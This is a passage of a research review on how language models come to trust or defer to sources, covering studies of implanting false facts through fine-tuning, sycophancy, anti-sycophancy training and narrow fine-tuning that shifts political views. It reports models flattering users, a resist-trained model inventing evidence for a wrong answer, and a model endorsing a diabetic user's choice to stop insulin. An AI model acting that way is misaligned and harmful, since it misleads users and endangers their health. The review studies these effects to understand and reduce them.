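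The effect was first noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Larger models also know more about famous people, which the task requires, so the trend doesn't prove that they are more sensitive to sources. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and an image classifier, and a weak version in a tiny model trained from scratch on lists of numbers.

The model didn't always favor the reliable tag. The second stage also included definitions with a tag the model had never seen. When asked directly for a person's name ("What is the name of xyz?"), the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, even though the reliable tag had always marked correct definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

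The anomaly matters for source loyalty because a loyal model should favour its source over a stranger. Perhaps the first stage mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag. If contrarian training worked the same way, it might teach a model to discount official bodies without making it favour any other source.

It is also unclear how the model does this. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect which tag had introduced a person. The classifier failed with the standard word order, which suggests that the model doesn't look up the source when it answers. It may have learned during training to store or retrieve claims marked with the reliable tag in a more usable way. A model that had absorbed the Vale Letter's claims like this might keep repeating them after it learned that the newsletter was selling tea, because the claims would no longer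 be labeled with their source.

### Prestige, warnings and rewards

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the experiment as the model inferring how reliable a source is from examples scattered through its training data. If so, the effect should appear only when the data shows a source's track record, and later work on larger models is broadly consistent with this.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts by training Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents. One was that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F. They then rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, which made no difference to how well the model learned the fact. Replacing technical terms with plain language weakened belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic. None of the sources had been right or wrong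 about anything else in the training, so the experiment tested the effect of a source's prestige but not of its track record.

Explicit warnings do little to stop a model from learning false claims. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged their own claims as false, and the models came to treat the claims as true. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the study, the models still showed belief in the false claims 88.6% of the time on average. The belief persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours representing a claim as true, and that a model can learn to treat the claim as false but tends to stop doing so under further training. A model trained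 on the Vale Letter's articles, each with a note that the newsletter is unreliable, might still believe the newsletter.

All of these studies trained models to predict text. Rewarding a model for following a source can have a more direct effect. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a small transformer and 800 artificial questions. Each question could come with a hint that named an answer and a source. Hints from the strong source were informative, but those from the weak source were not, and at first the model gave the weak source's hints no weight. The researchers then rewarded the model for choosing whatever answer the hint named, with the same reward for both sources. Afterwards it followed the weak source's hints to a substantial degree, although they still carried no information.

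The formula for p* predicts this. With the reward of 1 and b of 0.6 that Guo and colleagues used, it multiplies the odds of the hinted answer by about 5.3, whether or not the source is reliable. But their experiment directly rewarded the model for following the source, and contrarian training would do so only by accident.

### Whom do current models believe?

Models are also influenced by the sources named in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when the tables included source names. All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the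 bottom.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, every model favoured the social media user, even though the second copy added no information. The average shift was 30 percentage points, and 34 when the copies came from two different users. Naming both users above a single table shifted preferences by only 6 points, so the repeated text mattered much more than the number of people who agreed. Prompting the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the ranking. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect in one small model, Gemma 3 4B.

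The effect of repetition could easily be mistaken for loyalty. A model whose search results contain the Vale Letter's claim five times might adopt it without giving the Vale Letter any special weight. Asking the model which source it trusts doesn't help much either. When Schuster and colleagues asked which of two sources was more credible, the stated preference was the opposite of the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

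Just calling sources "experts" makes models agree with them much more often. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 yes-or-no questions and told them how some friends, experts or other language models had answered. They chose these answers at random, so half were wrong. When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine language models gave it. On moral questions the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

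In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed their original answer, but when they did on reading questions, they moved towards a human expert 91% of the time and towards a friend 40% of the time.

These results show that a label can change a model's answer even without an argument. They don't show that the models were wrong to defer. Experts usually know more than friends, and each question came in a separate prompt, so the models had no way to discover that these experts were guessing.

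A source can also influence a model without being named. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) study ideological mimicry, in which a model's political stance shifts towards the one suggested by the conversation. They tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one experiment, they changed only the loaded terms in a question, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

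Individual results differed widely from those averages. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. For the open-weight models, reversals were more common in multiple-choice answers (24.0%) than in free text (9.8%), and the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which AI judge scored the answers. Loaded terms can carry assumptions, so the two versions of a question weren't always equivalent.

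Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also told the models whether the user was liberal or conservative, and every model with enough usable answers shifted its answers towards the user's politics. In the tea example, a reader of the Vale Letter might ask about "the official tea scare" and get an answer that agrees with the Vale Letter. The model would be following the user's wording, and might answer differently if someone named the Vale Letter but used neutral terms.

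### Reliance that a source has earned

Relying on a source is often justified. If the Vale Letter had been right about 18 of the last 20 teas, a model that ignored it would be discarding evidence. Reliance is justified when the model gives a source about as much weight as the source's record on similar questions supports, and a loyal model gives it more than that.

The third experiment in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tests whether models use a source's record on one subject to judge its claims about others. Six models read about two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10, no better than chance. The models then rated explanations of other local events, such as whether goat pens or spirits of the burial ground had caused a summer fever. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points out of 100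 higher when the better forecaster supported it than when the other did. For a spiritual explanation, the difference was at most 6 points.

The models therefore didn't trust the better forecaster about everything, partly because spiritual explanations started with almost no support. When the prompt described a world with real spirits, the gap remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. The models may still have trusted the forecaster too much, because skill at forecasting a river isn't much evidence about what causes a fever.

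Guo and colleagues compared models with an exact standard. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and a source names the correct one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If option X is correct, the source names X with probability r. If some other option is correct, it names X with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, hearing the source name X should change the log-odds of X, which are log(p/(1 − p)) if p is its probability, by the logarithm of the ratio between these two:

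Δ = log(3r / (1 − r)).

This is zero when r is 25%, the accuracy of guessing, and negative below that. A source that is always wrong is useful, because it rules out whatever it names.

Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, fell far short of this standard. They moved towards the answer the source named even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but increased it by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Even a source described as a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved them slightly towards its answer. Both models did move away from X when a professor said the answer was not X, so they could follow a plain denial.

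Guo and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may handle a source's stated accuracy better. But *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, also found that language models had difficulty discounting unreliable sources. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that most of the 27 models tested couldn't reliably tell helpful outside information from harmful, although fine-tuning on varied combinations of sources helped.

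### Agreement is not enough

Frequent agreement with a source, S, isn't enough to show that a model is loyal to it, because two parties who never communicate can agree most of the time if both are usually right. If S and a model each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the questions.

They can also agree for worse reasons. A model that negates the consensus or repeats its graders' views can match S without being influenced by S, as in the orrel tea example.

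Showing that the model agrees more when it hears that S supports a claim isn't enough either. In the experiments on hints, telling Qwen or Gemma that the user's dog favoured an answer raised that answer's log-odds by about 2 or more on average. A shift of 2 would raise an answer's probability from 40% to 83%. An experimenter who tested only S and saw agreement rise from 40% to 85% could easily mistake a general tendency to follow hints for loyalty to S.

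### The reversal test

A better test changes what S says and keeps everything else the same. It resembles experiments in which political scientists attribute the same policy to different parties. For each of a few hundred claims, such as "orrel tea shortens colds", the experimenter gives the model the same summary of the evidence in every version of the prompt. In one version, nobody takes a position on the claim. In the other four, either S or a stranger affirms or rejects it.

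Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model agrees with 40% of the claims when nobody takes a position, 85% when S affirms them and 15% when S denies them. A stranger's opinion changes the 40% figure only slightly.

| Who takes a position | Model being tested | Model independent of S | Model that knows S is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A stranger affirms | 45% | 40% | 40% |
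| A stranger denies | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| S affirms | 85% | 40% | 50% |
| S denies | 15% | 40% | 31% |

An independent model would agree with about 40% of the claims in every row, because the evidence is the same throughout. That is also the right response if S has seen only the evidence in the prompt and judges it no better than the model does.

S might know something more, in which case some change in belief is reasonable. The last column shows how much. If S answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r, both when the claim is true and when it is false, its support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by r/(1 − r), and its rejection divides them by the same factor. For r = 0.6, the factor is 1.5. If we treat the 40% as a degree of belief, the odds start at 2 to 3. Support raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%, and rejection lowers them to 4 to 9, or 31%.

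The model being tested moves much further. The rise from 40% to 85% multiplies the odds by 8.5, which would be appropriate if S were right 89% of the time. The fall to 15% divides them by 3.8, which would be appropriate if S were right 79% of the time. The model's behaviour is justified if S is that accurate on questions like these, but if S is right only 60% of the time and the model has seen that record, the extra movement is evidence of loyalty.

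The stranger rows rule out the possibility that any opinion would have had the same effect. The denials rule out the possibility that just mentioning S beside a claim makes the model more likely to accept it. If the model agreed with 85% of the claims when S affirmed them and 60% when S denied them, the name alone would be making it more likely to agree. The stranger and S also need to use the same words and appear the same number of times, because loaded terms and repetition can also affect whether the model agrees.

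An experimenter could also change S's record, telling the model in one prompt that S got 18 of its last 20 claims right and in another that S got only 10 right. A model that relies on S for good reason should move much less toward S's claims in the second case, while a loyal one would move about as far in both. A model that can't use stated accuracy at all, like the two small ones above, would also move about as far in both, so the experimenter would need to change the stranger's record too, to see whether the model can respond to anyone's record.

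The test needs claims that S has not written about, because a model trained on S's articles may otherwise give S's answer even when the prompt names nobody. The 40% would then include some of S's influence, and the test would underestimate that influence. Detecting a small effect also takes many claims. With a separate set of 200 claims for each condition, the gap between 40% and 50% is only about twice its standard error. Using the same claims in every condition would make the comparison more precise.

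Researchers who used this test to measure the effect of contrarian training would also need to check the rows in which nobody takes a position. In the artificial experiment by Guo and colleagues, rewarding the model for following hints also changed its answers to questions without hints. Similarly, a model could absorb S's opinions until it gave them even when S wasn't named. The gap between its answers with and without S's name would then shrink as its dependence on S grew.

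## Does training a model to disagree make its judgement more independent?

Nobody seems to have tested contrarian training directly, but researchers have often trained models to disagree with users in order to reduce sycophancy. Sycophancy comes at least partly from preference data that rewards matching the user's views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic after pre-training. Anti-sycophancy training is the best-studied case of rewarding disagreement. It often reduces sycophancy, but several versions have also made models worse at accepting corrections.

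### Disagreeing with users and with experts

Anti-sycophancy training discourages a model from adopting the user's mistaken claims, whereas contrarian training discourages it from giving the consensus answer. The two can conflict when a user wrongly rejects the consensus. If medical bodies say that orrel tea affects blood pressure and a user insists that it doesn't, anti-sycophancy training rewards the model for giving the medical bodies' answer, which contrarian training would penalise.

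Training a model to disagree rewards it for not going along with someone, but the model can earn that reward by following different rules. Suppose that in every training example the user either challenges a correct answer or suggests a wrong one. The model could score perfectly by checking the user's claim, by always keeping its first answer, or by always contradicting the user. Only checking the claim involves independent judgement. To tell these rules apart, researchers need examples in which the user is right.

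### When the user is right

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered a question wrongly. To each question they added a suggestion from the user, who gave the correct answer but said "I am not sure", and they counted how often the model accepted the suggestion.

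After being fine-tuned to disagree with false claims, Llama 2 accepted only 35.2% of correct suggestions, Mistral 27.4% and Qwen 46.7%. The test included only correct suggestions, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The acceptance rates therefore need to be read alongside each model's accuracy on user questions that contained a false claim.

| Method | Mistral: right suggestions accepted | Mistral: accuracy despite false claims | Qwen: right suggestions accepted | Qwen: accuracy despite false claims |
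|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 27.4% | 23.8% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
| Prompt to think step by step | 60.9% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 35.9% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| SMART | 64.8% | 42.6% | 79.6% | 50.3% |

Without fine-tuning or special prompting, false claims cut Mistral's accuracy from 48.4% to 8.1% and Qwen's from 56.7% to 11.5%. Prompting the models to think step by step made little difference, so their high acceptance of correct suggestions mostly reflects a willingness to accept any suggestion. Fine-tuning helped them resist false claims but also made them reject most true ones.

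Beigi and colleagues don't report an acceptance rate for the untreated models, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The step-by-step prompt is the nearest comparison because it doesn't change the weights. The fine-tuned models accepted 27 to 40 percentage points fewer corrections than the prompted ones. Some rejections were reasonable, since a hesitant suggestion from a stranger is weak evidence.

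SMART, the researchers' own method, did best on both measures for these two models. It searches through many lines of reasoning and rewards each step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. If H(t) is the uncertainty left after step t, measured as entropy, that step earns

H(t − 1) − H(t).

SMART adds these rewards to one for a correct final answer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the better reasoning more likely. The comparison method in the third row rewards only the final answer. If every user claim in its training was false, the model could easily have earned that reward by contradicting the user. This could explain why it rejected so many good suggestions, but the explanation is untested.

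### Why balance the examples?

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) compared one-sided training with balanced training in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had pairs of models debate trivia questions and scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it. The better reply resisted a wrong argument in some of the resulting examples and accepted a correct one in others.

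They trained Llama 3.1 70B on the resisting examples alone, the accepting examples alone, or an even mixture. When the other side in a debate was right, the model reached the correct answer 61.5% of the time before training and 13.7% of the time after training only to resist. It also kept correct answers slightly less often, falling from 54.5% to 50.7%, though this varied widely between runs because some produced a model that refused to answer questions. Smaller models got better at keeping correct answers but also lost most of their ability to accept corrections.

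In one example, about the 1966 World Cup final, a debating partner correctly said that Martin Peters had scored for England. The model trained to resist made up evidence to support its disagreement, replying that it was an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller.

A test that measures only how often a model changes its answers would miss this damage. When a user asked the untrained 70B model whether it was sure, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The model trained to resist lost only 0.4 points, but its accuracy was 43.9% before the user questioned it.

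Balanced training gave much better results. The model kept 80.4% of its correct answers when the other side was wrong and reached the correct answer 68.7% of the time when the other side was right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that they could predict whether a balanced 8B model would switch answers about 96% of the time, using just the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference.

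This comes close to independence, because the model judged the answers without relying on how firmly someone stated them. But a model that relies on what it already finds plausible may reject a true claim that looked unlikely in its pre-training data, such as a correction to outdated medical advice that a developer needs it to accept.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, balanced the training examples for a similar reason, to keep the model from collapsing into "always disagree". Each trivia question produced two prompts, one in which the user believed a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrected it, and one in which the user believed the right answer and the preferred reply agreed. With only the first kind of prompt, a model that always disagreed would choose the preferred reply every time. With equal numbers of both, a model that always disagreed or always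 agreed would choose it only half the time.

After training on 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, Mistral 7B agreed with false beliefs 2% of the time, down from 28%, and Gemma 2 2B did so 28% of the time, down from 52%. Pandey compared these models with untreated ones and with models trained on randomly shuffled preferences, but not with models trained on wrong opinions alone. The experiment therefore shows that balanced training can reduce sycophancy, but the evidence that balance prevents over-correction comes from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues.

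The models could apparently already tell that many of the users' claims were wrong, and anti-sycophancy training may mainly have made them more likely to act on this. Pandey found a small set of attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words, that were active both when a model judged a false statement and when a user pressed it to agree with one. Silencing them in Gemma 2 2B made it agree with false beliefs far more often but barely changed its accuracy in judging statements on their own (69% before, 70% after). A detector trained to spot users' false beliefs from a model's internal activity also spotted false statements about as well after the anti-sycophancy training as before.

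### Pressure and evidence

The most detailed study of over-correction is by Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They distinguish two reasons for changing an answer. Unsupported yielding means giving up a correct answer after pressure that contains no new information. Rational updating means correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. They measure them as

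yielding rate = correct first answers abandoned under pressure / all correct first answers,

updating rate = wrong first answers corrected after evidence / all wrong first answers.

A good model should have a low yielding rate under pressure and a high updating rate when given evidence. The researchers applied pressure by having the user name a wrong answer and ask whether the model was sure. They supplied evidence by giving the model a short reference note that supported the right answer. They also presented the same note as the user's own view, to see whether it mattered who supplied the evidence.

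The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure people and things), AQuA (algebra problems) and EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false). The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Before training, the average yielding rate was 70.5% for Llama 3.1 and 17.1% for Qwen3. Every model updated less, on average, when the evidence came from the user.

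Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. One set of pairs taught it to resist pressure, a second taught it to update on evidence, and a third combined the two. This is how the rates changed for Llama 3.1 on questions held out from training, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
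| EX-FEVER | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Resist pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

Over-correction is clearest on EX-FEVER. On the questions used to prepare the training, the original model corrected 79.9% of its wrong answers after reading a note and 56.4% when the user supplied the same text. If those rates were similar on the held-out questions, training the model to resist pressure reduced them to about 26% and 8%.

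On PopQA, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding and improved updating, so over-correction isn't inevitable. Across all the models and datasets, training to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but at least one of the two updating rates fell in 9 of those 12. Some of these losses were tiny, such as the 3-point fall on TruthfulQA, which amounts to roughly two questions. But in five of the nine cases, at least one updating rate fell by more than 10 points.

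All four failures were with Qwen3, which became more likely to yield on every dataset. It had rarely yielded before training, so it had less room to improve. Training a model to update on evidence can also make it yield more. After Llama 3.1 was trained only to update, its updating from notes on AQuA rose by 15.0 points, but its yielding rose by 11.7.

Combining the two goals worked well for Llama 3.1 on three of the four datasets and removed the loss on EX-FEVER, but it was less reliable elsewhere. In 7 of the 16 cases, it improved at least one of the three rates and worsened another. All the notes supported the right answer, so the study can't show whether a model that updated more would also have followed a misleading note.

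### One mechanism or two?

Training a model to resist pressure might also make it update less on evidence, because the network uses some of the same parts to respond to both. Ma and colleagues listed the neurons, or individual units, that did most to shift a model between right and wrong answers, with one list for pressure and another for evidence. The top 50 neurons on the two lists overlapped by 38% to 90%, compared with less than 0.03% for lists chosen at random. The average changes that pressure and evidence caused in the model's internal activity were also similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

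These similarities may be partly artificial. The researchers measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so some of the similarity could come from receiving any second message. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. After shuffling the labels, Lee still got values of 0.6 to 0.9, and withdrew the measurement.

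Removing parts of a network gives stronger evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then set them to zero. This made the models less sycophantic, but also less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when the source was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to normal.

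The researchers then repeated the selection using examples that contained claims from reliable sources but no user opinions. About a third of the selected weights were the same as before, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new sycophancy examples. The model therefore probably uses some of the same mechanisms to respond to user opinions and to reliable sources.

Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a form of in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer using information in the prompt. The mistake, they say, is giving the user's unsupported opinion too much weight. They tested this by attaching the same false claim to different sources and showing it to two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The models followed credible sources more often than they followed users, and followed a source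 more often when the prompt described it as having a better record. They followed the user about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer, which counts against the idea that they were mainly seeking approval.

Models that deferred less to users also deferred less to credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source suggested the right answer. System prompts telling a model to be less sycophantic also lowered its deference to both users and sources, so the difference between the models may not be due only to Opus 5 being more confident in its first answers.

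Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, has a similar side effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy also reduced agreement in general. With neutrally worded prompts, agreement with correct statements fell by 30%, although the model showed almost no sycophancy on these prompts before steering.

The link between resisting and updating may be weaker when models have room to reason. In the experiments on sources, Shapira and colleagues asked models to reply with only the letter of an option. Lee tested the effect of reply length by telling small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limiting the length of their replies. When the limit rose from 96 to 1,024 tokens, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3 4B corrected rose from 12.3% to 43.2%, and the share of right answers it abandoned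 rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

The longer replies raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by 5.7 points, from a starting accuracy of 66%. A challenge raises accuracy whenever the starting accuracy a is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Here that threshold is about 76%. Lee also found that internal activity associated with correcting wrong answers helped predict which right answers a model would abandon, even after accounting for its confidence, but only when its reply was cut short. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters and the challenge contained no evidence, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to users who give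 reasons.

### Does another source gain influence?

Anti-sycophancy training reduced updating from reference notes as well as from users. If it had moved trust from users to some other source, updating from the notes should have held steady or risen. On EX-FEVER, Llama 3.1's updating from the notes fell even more than its updating from the user. On AQuA, the user lost much more influence than the notes did, which suggests some particular distrust of users. The prompts that Shapira and colleagues used also reduced the influence of credible sources and the user.

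The substitutes that appear in these experiments are reflexive negation, as in the debating model that turned Peters's goal into an own goal, and a loss of responsiveness to evidence, as in Llama 3.1 on EX-FEVER. A model that always contradicts the user is no more independent than one that always agrees, because the user's opinion still determines its answer. None of the experiments shows a model becoming attached to another source.

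The researchers also gave the model little chance to become loyal to one source. They scored answers against known facts, and no single named source reliably predicted the reward, whereas the Vale Letter would if the graders shared its opinions.

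## How far does training on one narrow stance spread?

A developer might want a model to reject the consensus on a single subject, such as food safety, without changing its other answers. That may be hard to do, because in several experiments, fine-tuning on a narrow set of opinions changed a model's answers on subjects absent from the training data. These changes are a clue to what a model falls back on when it is given no replacement for the consensus. All the experiments trained models on example answers rather than by rewarding dissent.

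The most thorough of these studies is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers, most of them moderate in tone, about economics, music, food safety or workplace policy, and then asked it about subjects ranging from criminal justice to holidays. They use the term "ideological generalisation" for the spread of a narrow stance to unrelated subjects.

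### Two hundred answers about economics

The main experiment used 200 technical questions, and Claude Opus 4 wrote three answers to each: right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced. For example, on what determines the best tax base, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, and the left-leaning one favours progressive taxes that reach capital gains and wealth transfers. Claude's instructions forbade any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics, and all the answers passed OpenAI's moderation check. A separate copy of GPT-4.1 was trained on each set of 200 answers, along with the questions but not the instructions.

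To measure the spread, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For a question p and a subject k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model),

where s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated replies to the same question. If the original model averaged 0.65 on a question about prison sentences and the fine-tuned one averaged 0.35, the shift would be −0.30, a move to the right. The shift for a whole subject is the average over its questions.

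Outside economics, the mean shift was −0.186 after right-leaning training and +0.168 after left-leaning training. In another analysis in the same paper, covering ten subjects, the mean shifts were −0.20 and +0.20, and all ten subjects moved in the expected direction. The right-leaning model moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). Answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved (−0.02 and +0.05), so the training hadn't simply pushed every answer one way.

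The balanced answers also moved the model to the right, by about 0.05. GPT-4.1 started left of centre, with an average score of 0.58, so a shift away from the original model may bring it closer to neutral.

More ordinary training data had similar effects. Practical answers about portfolios, pricing and revenue forecasts produced shifts of −0.135 and +0.131, depending on their slant. Fifty answers about hiring, performance reviews and office conflicts, written in the style of a diversity consultant, produced a shift of +0.152. A company could easily train a model on such data without expecting the model's answers about criminal justice to change.

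Training on musical taste had some of the most striking effects. The researchers trained one model on 100 short answers that expressed a preference for country music over hip-hop and recommended songs with clean lyrics. They then gave it the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire that compares a person's views on 38 policy statements with those of the parties. The original GPT-4.1's answers matched the Greens most closely, at 86.1%, and matched the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, at 24.2%. After the music training, the closest match was the AfD, at 88.8%.

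### How solid are the shifts?

GPT-4.1 was judging copies of itself, so the researchers had three other models score the same replies from the economics-trained models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.98 to 0.99, and each new judge's scores matched the direction of at least 97% of the 121 statistically significant shifts. The size of the shifts varied more between judges. The right and left shifts were −0.14 and +0.24 when scored by GPT-4o, but −0.21 and +0.15 when scored by Claude Sonnet 5, so it isn't clear which kind of training moved the model further.

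A test with no judge showed the same overall pattern. The models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% after right-leaning training and 86% after left-leaning training. These figures average over both orders of the answers, because right-leaning training also made the model more likely to choose whichever came first. When the right-leaning answer always came first, the shift from right-leaning training looked about 40% larger.

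The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, at −0.04 for right-leaning training and +0.09 for left-leaning training. Balanced training moved Gemma further right (−0.06) than right-leaning training did, so the right-leaning content can't explain the rightward shift on this measure. The forced-choice test, however, put the three Gemma models in the expected order. The reported margins of error cover variation between questions but not any variation between repeated training runs.

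Both shifts shrank when the researchers added 200 generic answers, on topics such as programming, to each set of 200 economics answers. The left-leaning shift fell by half, to +0.10, and remained significant on all ten subjects. The right-leaning shift shrank to −0.02 and remained significant on only two. Graham and colleagues suggest that dilution weakened the right-leaning training more because that training was working against the model's original lean.

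### Could a prompt do the same?

Few-shot prompting means putting examples in the prompt instead of training on them. The researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to continue with the same perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of pairs. They define amplification as the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the prompted model's shift.

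| Questions | Method | Right-leaning examples | Left-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | Prompt | −0.21 | +0.17 |
| New economics questions | Fine-tuning | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| Ten other subjects | Prompt | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| Ten other subjects | Fine-tuning | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Within economics, putting five examples in a prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. Outside economics, it produced about three-quarters of the left-leaning shift and almost none of the right-leaning one. Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview which direction fine-tuning will shift a model's answers. This recommendation seems too strong for the right-leaning examples. Training on them moved answers on criminal justice far to the right, the largest shift in the experiment, but using them in a prompt moved those answers slightly to the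 left.

The training set also contained 200 examples while the prompt contained five, so some of the amplification may come from the number of examples rather than the change to the weights.

### A hundred answers against food-safety advice

In the experiment closest to contrarian training, researchers trained a model on 100 answers that reject standard food safety advice. One answer says that the temperature range in which bacteria multiply is "more flexible than we're told" and recommends trusting the senses over thermometers. Unlike the economics answers, these are false. The researchers trained two other models on the same questions, one with scientific answers and one with accurate answers in the tone of a wellness magazine.

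The models replied to 40 test messages in which a user describes a dangerous belief or plan. In one, the user has stopped taking insulin because they believe blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes. A judge scored how firmly each reply corrected the user, from 0 (full validation) to 1 (firm correction).

| Model | Pushback | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 94.6% |
| Scientific answers | 0.82 | 94.2% |
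| Accurate answers, wellness tone | 0.58 | 94.5% |
| False answers, mainstream-sceptical | 0.10 | 78.4% |

The model trained on false answers endorsed nearly every delusion. Training on false wellness answers reduced pushback by 0.64, while training on accurate ones reduced it by 0.16, so tone alone might explain a quarter of the drop. The rest could come from the false claims or from the distrust of official advice, which appeared together in the training answers. Training another model on equally false answers that appeal to official bodies could separate the two effects.

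The model's credulity also spread widely across topics. On a scale from rigorous to credulous, its replies rose by 0.88 on health and 0.87 on history, out of a possible 1. The rise was 0.59 even on hobbies and practical skills, where there is little to be credulous about. The scale measures style rather than accuracy, so some of the rise probably reflects a wellness-magazine voice that the model now used for everything.

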